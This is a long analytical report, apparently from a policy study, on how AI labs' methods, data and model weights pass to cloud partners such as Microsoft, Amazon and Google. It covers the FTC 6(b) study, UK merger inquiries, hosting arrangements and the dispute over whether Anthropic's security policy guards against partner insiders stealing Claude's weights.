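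Microsoft is more careful in its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure of the kind that EU law requires. It says there that it did not use publicly available general-purpose models "to create synthetic outputs for direct training". The word "direct" leaves room for indirect uses, such as grading. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts, Microsoft had other AI models judge many of the answers. A judge from another lab would pass on some of its preferences through the scores, even if the new model never trained on its text. Microsoft says that internal models graded the instruction-following, tool-use and agentic data, but in the summary it does not say the same of the models that judged style or factual accuracy.

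Copilot is another possible route for OpenAI's models to influence Microsoft's. Microsoft used conversations from the consumer version as training inputs and to build the reward models that score answers. It says it never used the logged replies as the text to imitate. But in a conversation with several turns, the input includes Copilot's earlier replies, many of which OpenAI's models wrote. Microsoft doesn't say whether it removed them. They would influence the model much less than answers it had to reproduce. The users' questions were probably worth more to Microsoft, and it has so many of them partly because it could build Copilot on OpenAI's models.

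In the summary, Microsoft also lists training data collected as late as July 2026 for a model it released on 2 June, and does not explain the date. The version it put on the EU market on 12 August may therefore have had further training.

These statements cover data and outputs much better than methods. An engineer who had read OpenAI's code could use what they learned to avoid an approach that OpenAI had found useless, yet still write every line of a new system, and Suleyman's claim that Microsoft built the system itself would remain true.

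### Disputes over what OpenAI had to share

The earliest known dispute was over a missed safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before the public could use them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India with an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. This is the best supported of the disputes, because a named person made the allegation and the company eventually confirmed its main points. It also shows that OpenAI's release checks work only if a partner with its own copy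 of a model follows them.

The evidence that Suleyman studied OpenAI's secrets is weaker. In June 2024 Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had been looking at the algorithms behind models such as GPT-4, and that some OpenAI staff resented it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Suleyman declined to comment. Semafor's sources said Microsoft had rights to products OpenAI had launched, but not to its research projects. The rights published in October 2025 were wider, so either the companies had expanded them or the sources gave an incomplete account.

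That autumn, on a video call with senior people from both companies, Microsoft's Suleyman asked OpenAI to explain how its new reasoning model, o1, worked. He was annoyed that Microsoft hadn't received documentation of how OpenAI had programmed it to think before answering, according to The Information, which cited one person present and two other Microsoft employees whom colleagues had briefed. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that Suleyman had yelled at an OpenAI employee on a video call because new technology was arriving too slowly. Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?* repeated the Times report. The two accounts may well describe the same call. The Times also reported OpenAI's complaint that Microsoft engineers had downloaded its software without following the agreed protocol.

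The o1 dispute shows why a copy of a model may not be enough for a licensee. Anyone who runs o1's weights can read the full reasoning text that OpenAI hid from ordinary customers, but can't see which problems OpenAI trained the model on, how it rewarded good reasoning or how it kept the training stable. Microsoft needed that information to build a comparable model, and perhaps also to repair or extend o1 without OpenAI's help.

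In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed over Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools that OpenAI had agreed to buy for about $3 billion. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have given it access to Windsurf's as well, although Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in June that OpenAI wanted to prevent Microsoft from getting that access. The purchase collapsed in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology instead. If the reporting is right, a broad licence can make it harder for a lab to buy other companies, because the seller's technology may go to one of the seller's rivals.

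Microsoft had a reasonable case in these disputes. It had paid for its rights, and its products would suffer if OpenAI failed or split again. To ensure the continuity Nadella promised in 2023, Microsoft would need documentation as well as weights, since a team can't easily continue a line of models it doesn't understand. OpenAI could reply that the man asking for the documentation was in charge of building OpenAI's replacement. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and machines, but each explanation it gave might help Microsoft do without it sooner. The same document would have helped Microsoft both maintain OpenAI's models and replace them, so the case for handing it over depended on which Microsoft employees would read it and what they could then do with it.

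### Whether access shortened Microsoft's path

If OpenAI's methods had given Microsoft a large advantage, Microsoft's own models should be strong compared with those of companies that had no licence. Microsoft AI's technical report allows a rough comparison on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects). The scores are percentages.

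| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 58.4 |

MAI-Thinking-1 is behind GPT-5.4 on all three tests. GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, since Microsoft also compared its work with GPT-5.5 at the conference. Suleyman described Microsoft as "neck and neck" with the state of the art of a few months earlier, which fits the software test fairly well but the command-line test badly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, because the other figures come from the companies' own announcements and Microsoft had not trained its model specifically for command-line work. In blind comparisons that Microsoft commissioned, human raters preferred its model to Anthropic's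 Sonnet 4.6.

The three models on the right come from Chinese companies with no licence to OpenAI's technology, and all of them beat Microsoft's on every test in the table. This is strong evidence that a company can reach this level of performance without the licence. The licence may still have helped Microsoft, since the Chinese companies may have had other advantages. According to Semafor, firms such as DeepSeek built their models by distilling American ones, a shortcut Microsoft says it refused to take.

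The development record in the technical report also looks more like that of a team working out its own methods than one following OpenAI's. Microsoft improved the base model over successive designs, until the earliest version trained on the GB200 chips would have needed 1.69 times as much computing to match its quality. Its early reinforcement learning runs sometimes collapsed, and engineers had to transfer the progress to a fresh copy of the model. The main training algorithm and the first prompt template came from DeepSeek's published work. So by 2026, an outsider could learn from public papers much of what Suleyman had asked OpenAI to explain in 2024. But a company has no reason to publish what it learned in confidence, so the absence of OpenAI's methods from the report is only modest evidence that Microsoft didn't use them.

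Access to OpenAI's models may have delayed Microsoft's own. The contract capped the size of Microsoft's models until October 2025, and a company that already licenses a good model has less reason to pay for another. In 2024 Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, argued that it made no sense for Microsoft to spend tens of billions of dollars on a model as large as the one it was helping OpenAI to build when it could use OpenAI's models. Suleyman seemed content with a similar position two years later. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI*, that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier".

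Years of serving OpenAI's models have more clearly helped Microsoft's products. They gave the company customers, usage records and experience of what office workers want from AI. Microsoft says a version of its model tuned for Excel now performs about as well there as GPT-5.4, at up to a tenth of the cost. Microsoft projected the cost figure from public prices. For tasks like this, Microsoft could replace OpenAI's models without matching the best of them.

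The end of research transfers may be a better test of how much they mattered. Microsoft first used the training data for MAI-Thinking-1 in March 2026, when it still had a right to OpenAI's research methods, and released the model five weeks after the April agreement. It will have to build later models with fewer new methods from OpenAI, or none. If those models catch up with OpenAI's, the transfers probably mattered little, but if they fall further behind, the cause will be harder to identify because OpenAI's larger training runs could have the same effect.

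## Embedded engineers, joint meetings and reporting rights

OpenAI's wind-down of research transfers to Microsoft presumably covers what the lab hands over deliberately, such as documents and code. Engineers from the two companies also learn from each other when they fix a fault or plan a data centre together, without anyone having to approve a transfer. Investors learn still more from financial reports and board papers. The FTC's staff report of January 2025 is the best public evidence on these exchanges, because the agency could force the companies to hand over internal documents.

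### How engineers pass on know-how

Suppose a lab's new model runs too slowly on a cloud company's chips. An engineer from the cloud company measures how long the chips spend on each operation, which reveals a good deal about the size of the layers and the memory each conversation uses. The engineer then rewrites the slowest operations, or stores some of the weights less precisely and checks whether the answers get worse. By the end, the engineer knows much of the architecture and which shortcuts leave the answers good enough. The same shortcuts would probably work on similarly designed models.

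Debugging can expose the training recipe too. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and when it stalls, the cause may be a bad cable, a bug in the cloud company's software or a mistake in the lab's code. Engineers from the lab and the cloud company have to compare their records to find the cause. The lab may need to explain how it splits the model across the chips and how often it saves its progress. If the hardware looks healthy, the lab may also have to show how the model's error has fallen during the run, which indicates how well the recipe works.

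In a design review, the lab explains what its next models will need before the cloud company commits money to a building or a network. A chip designer may need even more detail. Regular meetings cover smaller matters such as release dates, shortages and complaints. Few of these details reveal much on their own, but someone who attends every week for a year will notice which projects the lab has expanded and which it no longer mentions.

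An embedded engineer gets all of this and also hears casual conversations. The engineer can learn why the lab chose one method over another, including from colleagues who argued against the choice.

### Why this is hard to log or reverse

A lab can record who copied a file, when, and to which machine, and it can require the partner to delete the file and certify the deletion. For a meeting, the lab may have an attendance list and perhaps some slides, but no record of which remark turned out to be useful.

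Know-how also takes up much less space than model weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, so a security team can look for unusual transfers of that size. But an engineer needs only one sentence to pass on the advice to change the order of the training data. Knowledge of a failed experiment is even harder to trace, because a company that uses it to avoid the same approach leaves no sign of that in its code.

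Engineers who go back to their own employer take what they learned with them. After a year they may not remember which ideas were theirs and which were the lab's, and they may already have repeated some of the lab's ideas to colleagues who never worked with it. Some contracts allow staff to use what they remember. The employer can limit the damage by keeping these engineers off competing projects for a time.

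Several things limit what partners can learn this way. An engineer who tunes inference may never see the training data, methods go out of date, and making use of a hint takes considerable skill. But the cloud companies employ people with that skill. One company in the FTC's study wrote that there were "only a few groups in the world who understand the methodology" of training a large language model, which suggests that a few months inside one of those groups could be very valuable.

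### What the FTC asked for

The FTC sent its orders to the five companies in January 2024 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without a specific law enforcement purpose. It asked for contracts and side letters, the reasons for each deal, and information about any board seats. It also asked for the subjects, attendees and dates of regular meetings, so its study covered influence and information sharing as well as money.

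The FTC staff's report doesn't make clear whether a lab or a cloud company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology, or whether the knowledge that company meant went mainly in one direction. Staff exchanges can help both sides, and labs also received engineering support from their cloud partners, for example to fix faults that were blocking their work.

In another document, the company expressed interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner to speed up inference, improve fine-tuning, support training and research new architectures. These tasks range from ordinary customer support to the lab's core research, and the same people might do all of them. A contract that allowed support but banned research transfers would be hard to apply to such a team.

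The cloud partners also had more direct access to models and methods. According to FTC staff, "multiple" partnerships gave them access to some of the labs' core technologies, which the staff said included models, training methods and source code. In some cases the partner could test or commercialise what it received. The study covered only Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, so "multiple" must include Amazon or Google. Their access may have been much more limited, though, since a right to offer Claude to cloud customers could be enough to count.

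One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner lab's outputs. It wrote that the outputs could "accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. Another cloud company was interested in accessing its partner lab's data directly.

Cloud companies disagreed about the purpose of this access, or perhaps changed their minds. The company that saw its partnerships as a "bridge" to its own model was more likely Amazon or Microsoft than Google, which already had Gemini, but this is a guess. At another meeting, executives of a cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. A company that thinks this way has less reason to study its partner's methods than one that sees the partnership as temporary.

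### Revenue, customers and advance notice

At least one cloud partner could see how many customers were buying API access directly from its partner lab. A cloud company normally can't see these direct sales, only those it bills itself. One company in the study called the labs' financial information "very sensitive". The cloud partner that viewed weekly revenue trends also received updates on customers, so it could have noticed a successful product long before the lab announced any figures.

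One company told the FTC that product and business teams might meet to discuss questions, suggest improvements or give updates on a company's performance and financial condition. Mixing technical and commercial subjects in one meeting makes it harder to decide who should attend.

Some rights give a partner information as a side effect. At least one agreement effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model through its own API before the model was on the partner's cloud. The partner's engineers would need to prepare for the model before its release, so they would know it was coming. At least one partnership also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

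A duty to ask for consent can have the same effect. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, describes an example in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the CMA blacked out the passages that might explain why. But OpenAI had still told Microsoft what one of Microsoft's competitors was considering.

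OpenAI's deal with Apple, announced in June 2024, is a similar case. The CMA cites an internal Microsoft document from March 2023 as evidence that Microsoft seemed content with the arrangement. Microsoft therefore appears to have known about the discussions about 15 months before the public did.

### Access, plans and use

The study has much more evidence of access than of misuse. The table separates what partners could see from what they planned to do and what they did.

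| Finding by FTC staff | How widespread | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Employees work inside the other company's teams | At least one partnership | Access; the number of people and their projects are not public |
| The cloud partner can reach some of the lab's core technology | At least two partnerships | Access, in some cases with a right to test or commercialise |
| The cloud partner wants to train its models on the lab's outputs | At least one cloud company | Access and a plan; no finding that the training took place |
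| The cloud partner sees the lab's revenue and customer numbers | At least one cloud company | Access, with regular updates |
| The cloud company compares customers' use of its own models and other companies' models | At least one cloud company | Use in business decisions |
| A cloud partner might be "cloning" its lab's research | One company | A risk that the company described |

Only one row shows a cloud company using what it learned, and that information came from running a platform that sells many companies' models. A cloud company can collect such information without any partnership. Microsoft said in May 2024 that its catalogue had nearly 1,700 models.

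The "cloning" remark is harder to weigh because FTC staff don't identify the company it came from, and the published text doesn't show whether the writer had a particular incident in mind. The remark does show that someone inside one of the five companies took the danger seriously enough to write it down. Another document recorded that a lab "continues to feel competitive threat from" its cloud partner, which is unsurprising when the partner is building similar products.

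The staff anonymised the material to protect trade secrets, so the study can't show whether its strongest findings all describe the same company. A single cloud company might embed engineers, train on its lab's outputs, read weekly sales figures and regard the partnership as a bridge, but the findings could equally describe three companies, each with a much narrower view of its partner.

All the evidence also predates the contracts now in force, including the 2025 and 2026 agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's computing commitments are now many times larger than they were when the FTC collected its documents. Larger projects need more joint engineering, so contact between the partners has probably grown, but nobody has published a comparable study of the newer agreements.

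### Two commissioners object to the predictions

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report, according to the FTC (2025), but two of them dissented from part of it. In Section 5, staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition, including through the cloud companies' access to sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation. He noted that the study took less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

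Melissa Holyoak joined Ferguson's statement and wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025). She described the evidence as "snapshots" but thought it gave a more detailed view of the partnerships than anyone had had before. Ferguson also valued the new material from company documents. He worried that large technology companies might control AI developers to weaken a competitive threat, so his objection wasn't a defence of the cloud companies.

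The two commissioners were right that a study of this kind can't predict the effect on competition, as the staff had said themselves. But readers who follow Ferguson's advice to skip Section 5 will miss its quotations from the companies' own papers, including the remarks about "cloning" and about learning the "art" of refining models. The quotations are evidence of what people inside the companies thought in 2024, even if the staff's forecasts are wrong.

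In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff left open how cloud companies share information between their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams. This matters to a lab because its weekly sales figures are fairly harmless in the hands of an investment manager who needs to value a stake, but much less so with the team that sets prices for a competing model.

### Board seats and observers

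A director votes on a company's decisions and owes the company legal duties. A board observer normally attends the meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. An observer seat can be almost as good as a directorship for learning about a company's plans.

Microsoft had weaker formal rights on OpenAI's board than its investment might suggest. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but the CMA found that it never did. The 2023 agreements did not include this right. Despite years of joint engineering and regular contact between senior managers, Microsoft had almost no warning before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

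Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Reuters described the departure as an attempt to stave off antitrust scrutiny. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would hold regular meetings with stakeholders to share progress and work together on safety and security. Microsoft could no longer observe the board's discussions, but it kept other sources of information, including disclosure duties in its contract with OpenAI. The CMA confirmed that these duties existed but redacted what OpenAI had to disclose.

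Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a director for more than three years. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on both boards until March 2023, when he left OpenAI's to avoid potential conflicts of interest. A shared director isn't free to pass one company's secrets to the other, but he still takes part in decisions at each company while knowing the other's plans.

Boards mostly discuss strategy, budgets and major risks. A partner could learn from board papers when a lab hopes to release a model or how much computing power it wants, but the papers are unlikely to contain a usable training recipe. Giving up a board seat therefore does little to stop the flow of technical knowledge between engineers.

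Amazon has no board seat at Anthropic but had negotiated other rights by 2024. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on that partnership lists Amazon's right to be consulted and give advice on significant business issues. If another company tried to take control of Anthropic, Amazon would hear of it first and have time to make a counteroffer. The summary also mentions a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in Amazon's own services, so Amazon's rights went beyond reselling Claude. Google had an advisory role in Anthropic's key business decisions, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*.

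### Why the UK merger inquiries closed

The CMA looked into all three partnerships and closed each case without a full investigation. UK merger law recognises three levels of control:

- **Material influence:** the ability to affect a company's commercial policy.
- **De facto control:** the ability to decide that policy in practice.
- **A controlling interest:** outright legal control, usually through votes.

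A deal qualifies for review if it gives the investor one of these levels or moves it to a higher one. The target's UK turnover or the companies' combined share of supply must also be large enough, and a time limit applies.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By the time the CMA took an interest, it was too late to review that change, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. Altman's dismissal and return had raised that suspicion. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had supported his return without directing it, and that OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by seeking new investors and other suppliers of computing power. It found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not de facto control.

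OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither kind of influence, but changed its account during the inquiry. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent, so it had reason to stress Microsoft's power. However, the CMA also saw internal papers from both companies that pointed to strong influence.

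The CMA decided the case on 5 March 2025, one day after it formally launched the merger inquiry. Critics thought political pressure to favour growth had shaped the outcome, and TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes the campaign group Foxglove's complaint that the government had been persuaded to "defang" the regulator. The one-day gap is poor evidence of such pressure, since the CMA had already been investigating for 15 months. The CMA's stated reason for its decision was that Microsoft had reduced its control over OpenAI's computing supply in January 2025.

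The CMA closed the Anthropic cases on simpler grounds. Amazon's partnership met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test, so the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, according to its statement in LBC's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. It did accept that consultation rights like Amazon's could in principle contribute to such influence. The CMA found that Google did not have material influence, and Sharecast's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Google's Anthropic investment* (2024) adds that Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million.

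None of these decisions settles whether a partner learned too much, because a cloud company could read every training recipe a lab has and still be unable to set the lab's prices or choose its products. The CMA examined Microsoft's licence only as a possible source of power over OpenAI's decisions. Its main concern was that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from competitors. It closed the case before assessing the effects on competition, and said that closing it was not a finding that the partnership raised no concerns.

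The European Commission and the French competition authority also began looking at these investments in early 2024. The Commission asked whether Microsoft's stake might fall under EU merger rules, which again depends on control.

In January 2025, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs predicted in *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* that scrutiny would increase under the new US administration. It based this partly on statements by Ferguson and Holyoak. The FTC's staff had not found that any of the five companies broke the law.

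In Britain, the case page for the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records no step after the publication of the full decision in April 2025. The CMA had cleared the partnership only "in its current form", which has changed twice since. Most of the changes made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, which would make de facto control harder to show. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on computing every few months, so it has very probably outgrown the turnover limit that ended its cases in 2024. The CMA would still need a new deal that increased Amazon's or Google's influence, and more meetings between engineers would not count as one.

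## Copies of a lab's models in partners' data centres

A cloud company can hold a copy of a lab's model without having any control over the lab, and its customers often can't tell whether it has one. When a bank uses Claude through its Amazon account, either Anthropic or Amazon may run the machine that produces the answers. The bill looks the same in both cases, but which company's employees handle the weights depends on the arrangement between the two companies.

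### Four ways to offer a model on another company's platform

A cloud company that only resells calls to a lab's model never receives the weights. Its platform checks the customer's account, forwards the request to servers the lab runs, passes back the answer and adds the charge to the customer's bill. The cloud company learns who the customers are and how much they use the model. Prompts and answers may also pass through its systems, so the contract has to settle whether the company can keep them, for example to distil a model of its own.

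A lab can also run its model on machines it rents in a host's data centre, where it installs its own software and loads the weights itself. The host can see how many machines the lab uses and how much power they draw, but its employees have no legitimate reason to open the model's files. A company can host a lab's models this way without selling them. SpaceXAI, which rents machines to Anthropic, probably does this.

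Sometimes the cloud company runs the copy. The lab delivers the weights and the inference code, and the cloud company's engineers install them, decide how many machines to use and replace the ones that fail. Some of these engineers need permission to handle the files, and they'll learn the model's size, memory use and speed as they work. They may serve the model but not study, adapt or train on it.

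A licensed copy, such as Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models, comes with some or all of those further rights.

The way Anthropic counts revenue from cloud marketplaces does not show which arrangement it uses. According to Business Standard, Anthropic contracts directly with customers who buy Claude through a marketplace, sets the prices and delivers the service. It therefore counts the full price as revenue, a practice that OpenAI says inflates Anthropic's sales by billions of dollars. "Delivers" here means that Anthropic is responsible to the customer for the service, and another company's staff could still run the machines.

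### Who runs Claude on three rival clouds

Amazon appears to run the copies of Claude that it sells through Bedrock. Its documentation has described a separate account for each model supplier in each region, which Amazon's Bedrock team operates and the supplier can't enter. Customer complaints in 2025 fit this description. The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits* describes Bedrock users who ran into usage limits and lacked features that Anthropic already offered through its own API, including prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing the same long text with every request. If Amazon had only been forwarding requests to Anthropic's servers, it should have been able to offer prompt caching much sooner.

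The complaints also show how much a host that runs a copy of a lab's model can affect the lab's sales. Some start-ups left Bedrock and bought directly from Anthropic. Amazon, which also sold its own models, had limited how much its customers could use Claude. It denied that it was short of capacity and said it had set the limits to give customers fair access.

Google's role is less clear. It sells Claude through its cloud and supplies Anthropic with its own AI chips, so its data centres very probably hold copies of Claude. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus explain how Google bills customers, but not which company's engineers run the model.

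When Claude became available on Microsoft's Foundry platform in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described the models as running on Anthropic's own infrastructure, with Microsoft handling access and billing. This may change, because Anthropic's commitment to buy computing power from Microsoft starts in November 2026, and Anthropic will presumably run Claude on some of Microsoft's machines.

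### OpenAI's models on Azure and on Amazon's cloud

Microsoft's data centres have held OpenAI's models under two arrangements. Microsoft runs its licensed copies for Azure customers and for its own products. OpenAI has also rented Azure machines for its own work, including training. A model that OpenAI is still developing could therefore be in a Microsoft data centre before Microsoft has any right to use it, because hosting the weights doesn't give Microsoft that right.

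Amazon's position is newer. The published terms of OpenAI's April 2026 agreement with Microsoft allow all four arrangements with Amazon. OpenAI could have Amazon forward requests to OpenAI's servers, rent Amazon's machines and run the model itself, deliver a copy for Amazon to run, or grant Amazon a licence like Microsoft's. Selling through Amazon's cloud doesn't require such a licence. If Amazon runs OpenAI's models the way it appears to run Claude, it will hold the weights of two leading labs' models while developing models that compete with both.

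### Gemini in Apple's products

Apple uses Google's technology inside its own products and doesn't resell Gemini, Google's family of models, as a cloud company would. The two companies announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would still run on its devices and private servers.

A model that runs on a phone has its weights on the phone, so Apple must at least hold copies of any small Gemini-based model it uses there. The largest Gemini models don't fit on a phone, so someone has to make a smaller version. If Google makes it, Apple needs only the small model's weights. If Apple makes it by distillation, it needs at least the large model's answers, and it would get better results if it could run the large model itself.

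According to press reports, Apple has the right to distil Gemini, but the companies' announcement doesn't mention this. Its phrase "based on" is loose enough to include distillation without confirming it. The announcement also leaves open whether Apple could keep using a distilled model after the partnership ended. Continued use would matter more to Google than the distillation itself. Apple could keep improving the model, although it would fall behind as Google released better ones.

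### What Anthropic tells investors about its partners

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls Amazon, Google and Microsoft "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic warns that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and might favour their own models. It adds that its ties to these companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

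In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said a cloud company that knows the lab's prices and terms could consider them when deciding how much computing power to give it or how hard to promote Claude. Anthropic wrote that these relationships could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute".

Companies list many dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning isn't evidence that a partner has misused anything. Anthropic's dependence on the cloud companies is easier to measure. Their share of its sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. At the end of 2025 they were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic says moving its work to other suppliers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of computing power less efficient.

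Anthropic presents the same relationships as an advantage, because the cloud companies' sales teams reach customers that it could not easily reach alone. In the first half of 2026, it paid cloud companies and other sales partners $2.7 billion more in fees than in the same period a year earlier.

These warnings concern prices, sales and computing power. A public dispute in November 2025 was about whether the same partners could take the model itself.

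### The dispute over Anthropic's security promise

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, requires stronger protection for more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of protection, ASL-3, for the first time, to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect that month, required a model at this level to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

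The policy listed "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees" among the attackers that this covered. Anthropic excluded both state programmes that specifically targeted it and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. A footnote to "internal employees" also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights".

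Anthropic added that exception, which narrowed its promise, in the same month that it first had to keep the promise. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic had probably broken this promise. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, starts from the premise that a lab's weights are no more secure than the data centres that hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that the weights were in many ordinary data centres. He argued that an executive at one of them could send in a team and have the access records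 altered, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a different machine. With unlimited physical access, he thought, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised in its policy. He didn't claim that anyone had carried out the theft, or consider Anthropic especially reckless. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

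The entrepreneur Max Hodak found even this far-fetched, because the damage to Microsoft if it were caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights made this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of discovery was below 10%. The expected gain would be

*0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03*

or 3% of Microsoft's market value. At a 10% chance of discovery, the theft would pay only if discovery cost the company less than 30% of its value. Hodak replied that executives don't make such calculations about a crime that could send them to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose executives had committed fraud over emissions tests with, in his view, much less to gain.

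### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. In a later private message, which Habryka summarised, he said that the May change to the policy dealt with the concern. He was saying that Anthropic met its standard on partners' machines, but that the standard didn't cover the attack Habryka had described.

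Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also called the attack out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people outside the company who have authorised access, and cited a US government definition that he thought supported him. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the term that way. On Habryka's reading, the exception covered perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines.

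Karnofsky then narrowed his interpretation, saying that he had taken "sophisticated" insiders to mean people authorised to access the weights. He didn't know why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought that those who did were fewer than the people inside Anthropic. On this reading, Anthropic had still promised to guard against a partner's employee who could reach the machines but had no permission to handle the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic did so successfully, but said that he didn't know all the details and that the decision wasn't his.

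On this interpretation, the strength of Anthropic's promise depends on who runs the copy. If Anthropic runs Claude on rented machines, nobody at the host needs authorised access, so the promise covers the host's whole staff. If Amazon runs Claude, the promise doesn't cover the engineers whom Anthropic has authorised to handle the weights. An executive who wanted the weights could order one of those engineers to copy them, so the exception also weakens the protection against the executive. Karnofsky added that Anthropic would still treat such a theft as a security incident.

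### How strong the accusation was

The policy's wording supports Habryka on one point and Anthropic on another. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean its own staff. But the footnote defines insiders by what they can access and doesn't mention their employer, so a cloud engineer fits the definition. Habryka also asked several AI models, and their answers supported his reading, but they are weak evidence of what Anthropic meant.

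A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The policy therefore addressed models on partners' machines, but this clause required only a written explanation and didn't specify which of the partner's employees the protections had to stop.

Habryka's evidence about what Anthropic was doing was weaker than his reading of the policy. Being able to buy Claude in a cloud region doesn't prove that the weights are there, because the platform may be forwarding requests. When Claude arrived on Microsoft's Foundry, for example, Microsoft was only reselling calls, but Habryka took it as a sign that the weights were now in many Microsoft data centres and suspected that this made the breach much worse. His inference is much safer for Amazon. Even there, a breach depends on whether the technical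 protection would have stopped a determined host, and neither side published enough to settle that.

Habryka showed that Anthropic's promise was ambiguous, but not that Anthropic had broken it. Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism and said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections for its models and said that security must protect against insiders. It recommended that the industry as a whole go further and guard against everyone, including the chief executive.

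If every company that holds a copy followed this recommendation, it would address Habryka's main worry, which was theft by a senior executive. But a recommendation to the industry doesn't bind Amazon or Google, and it isn't clear how far Anthropic will follow it if others don't. thezvi doesn't consider anything in the new policy a real commitment, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

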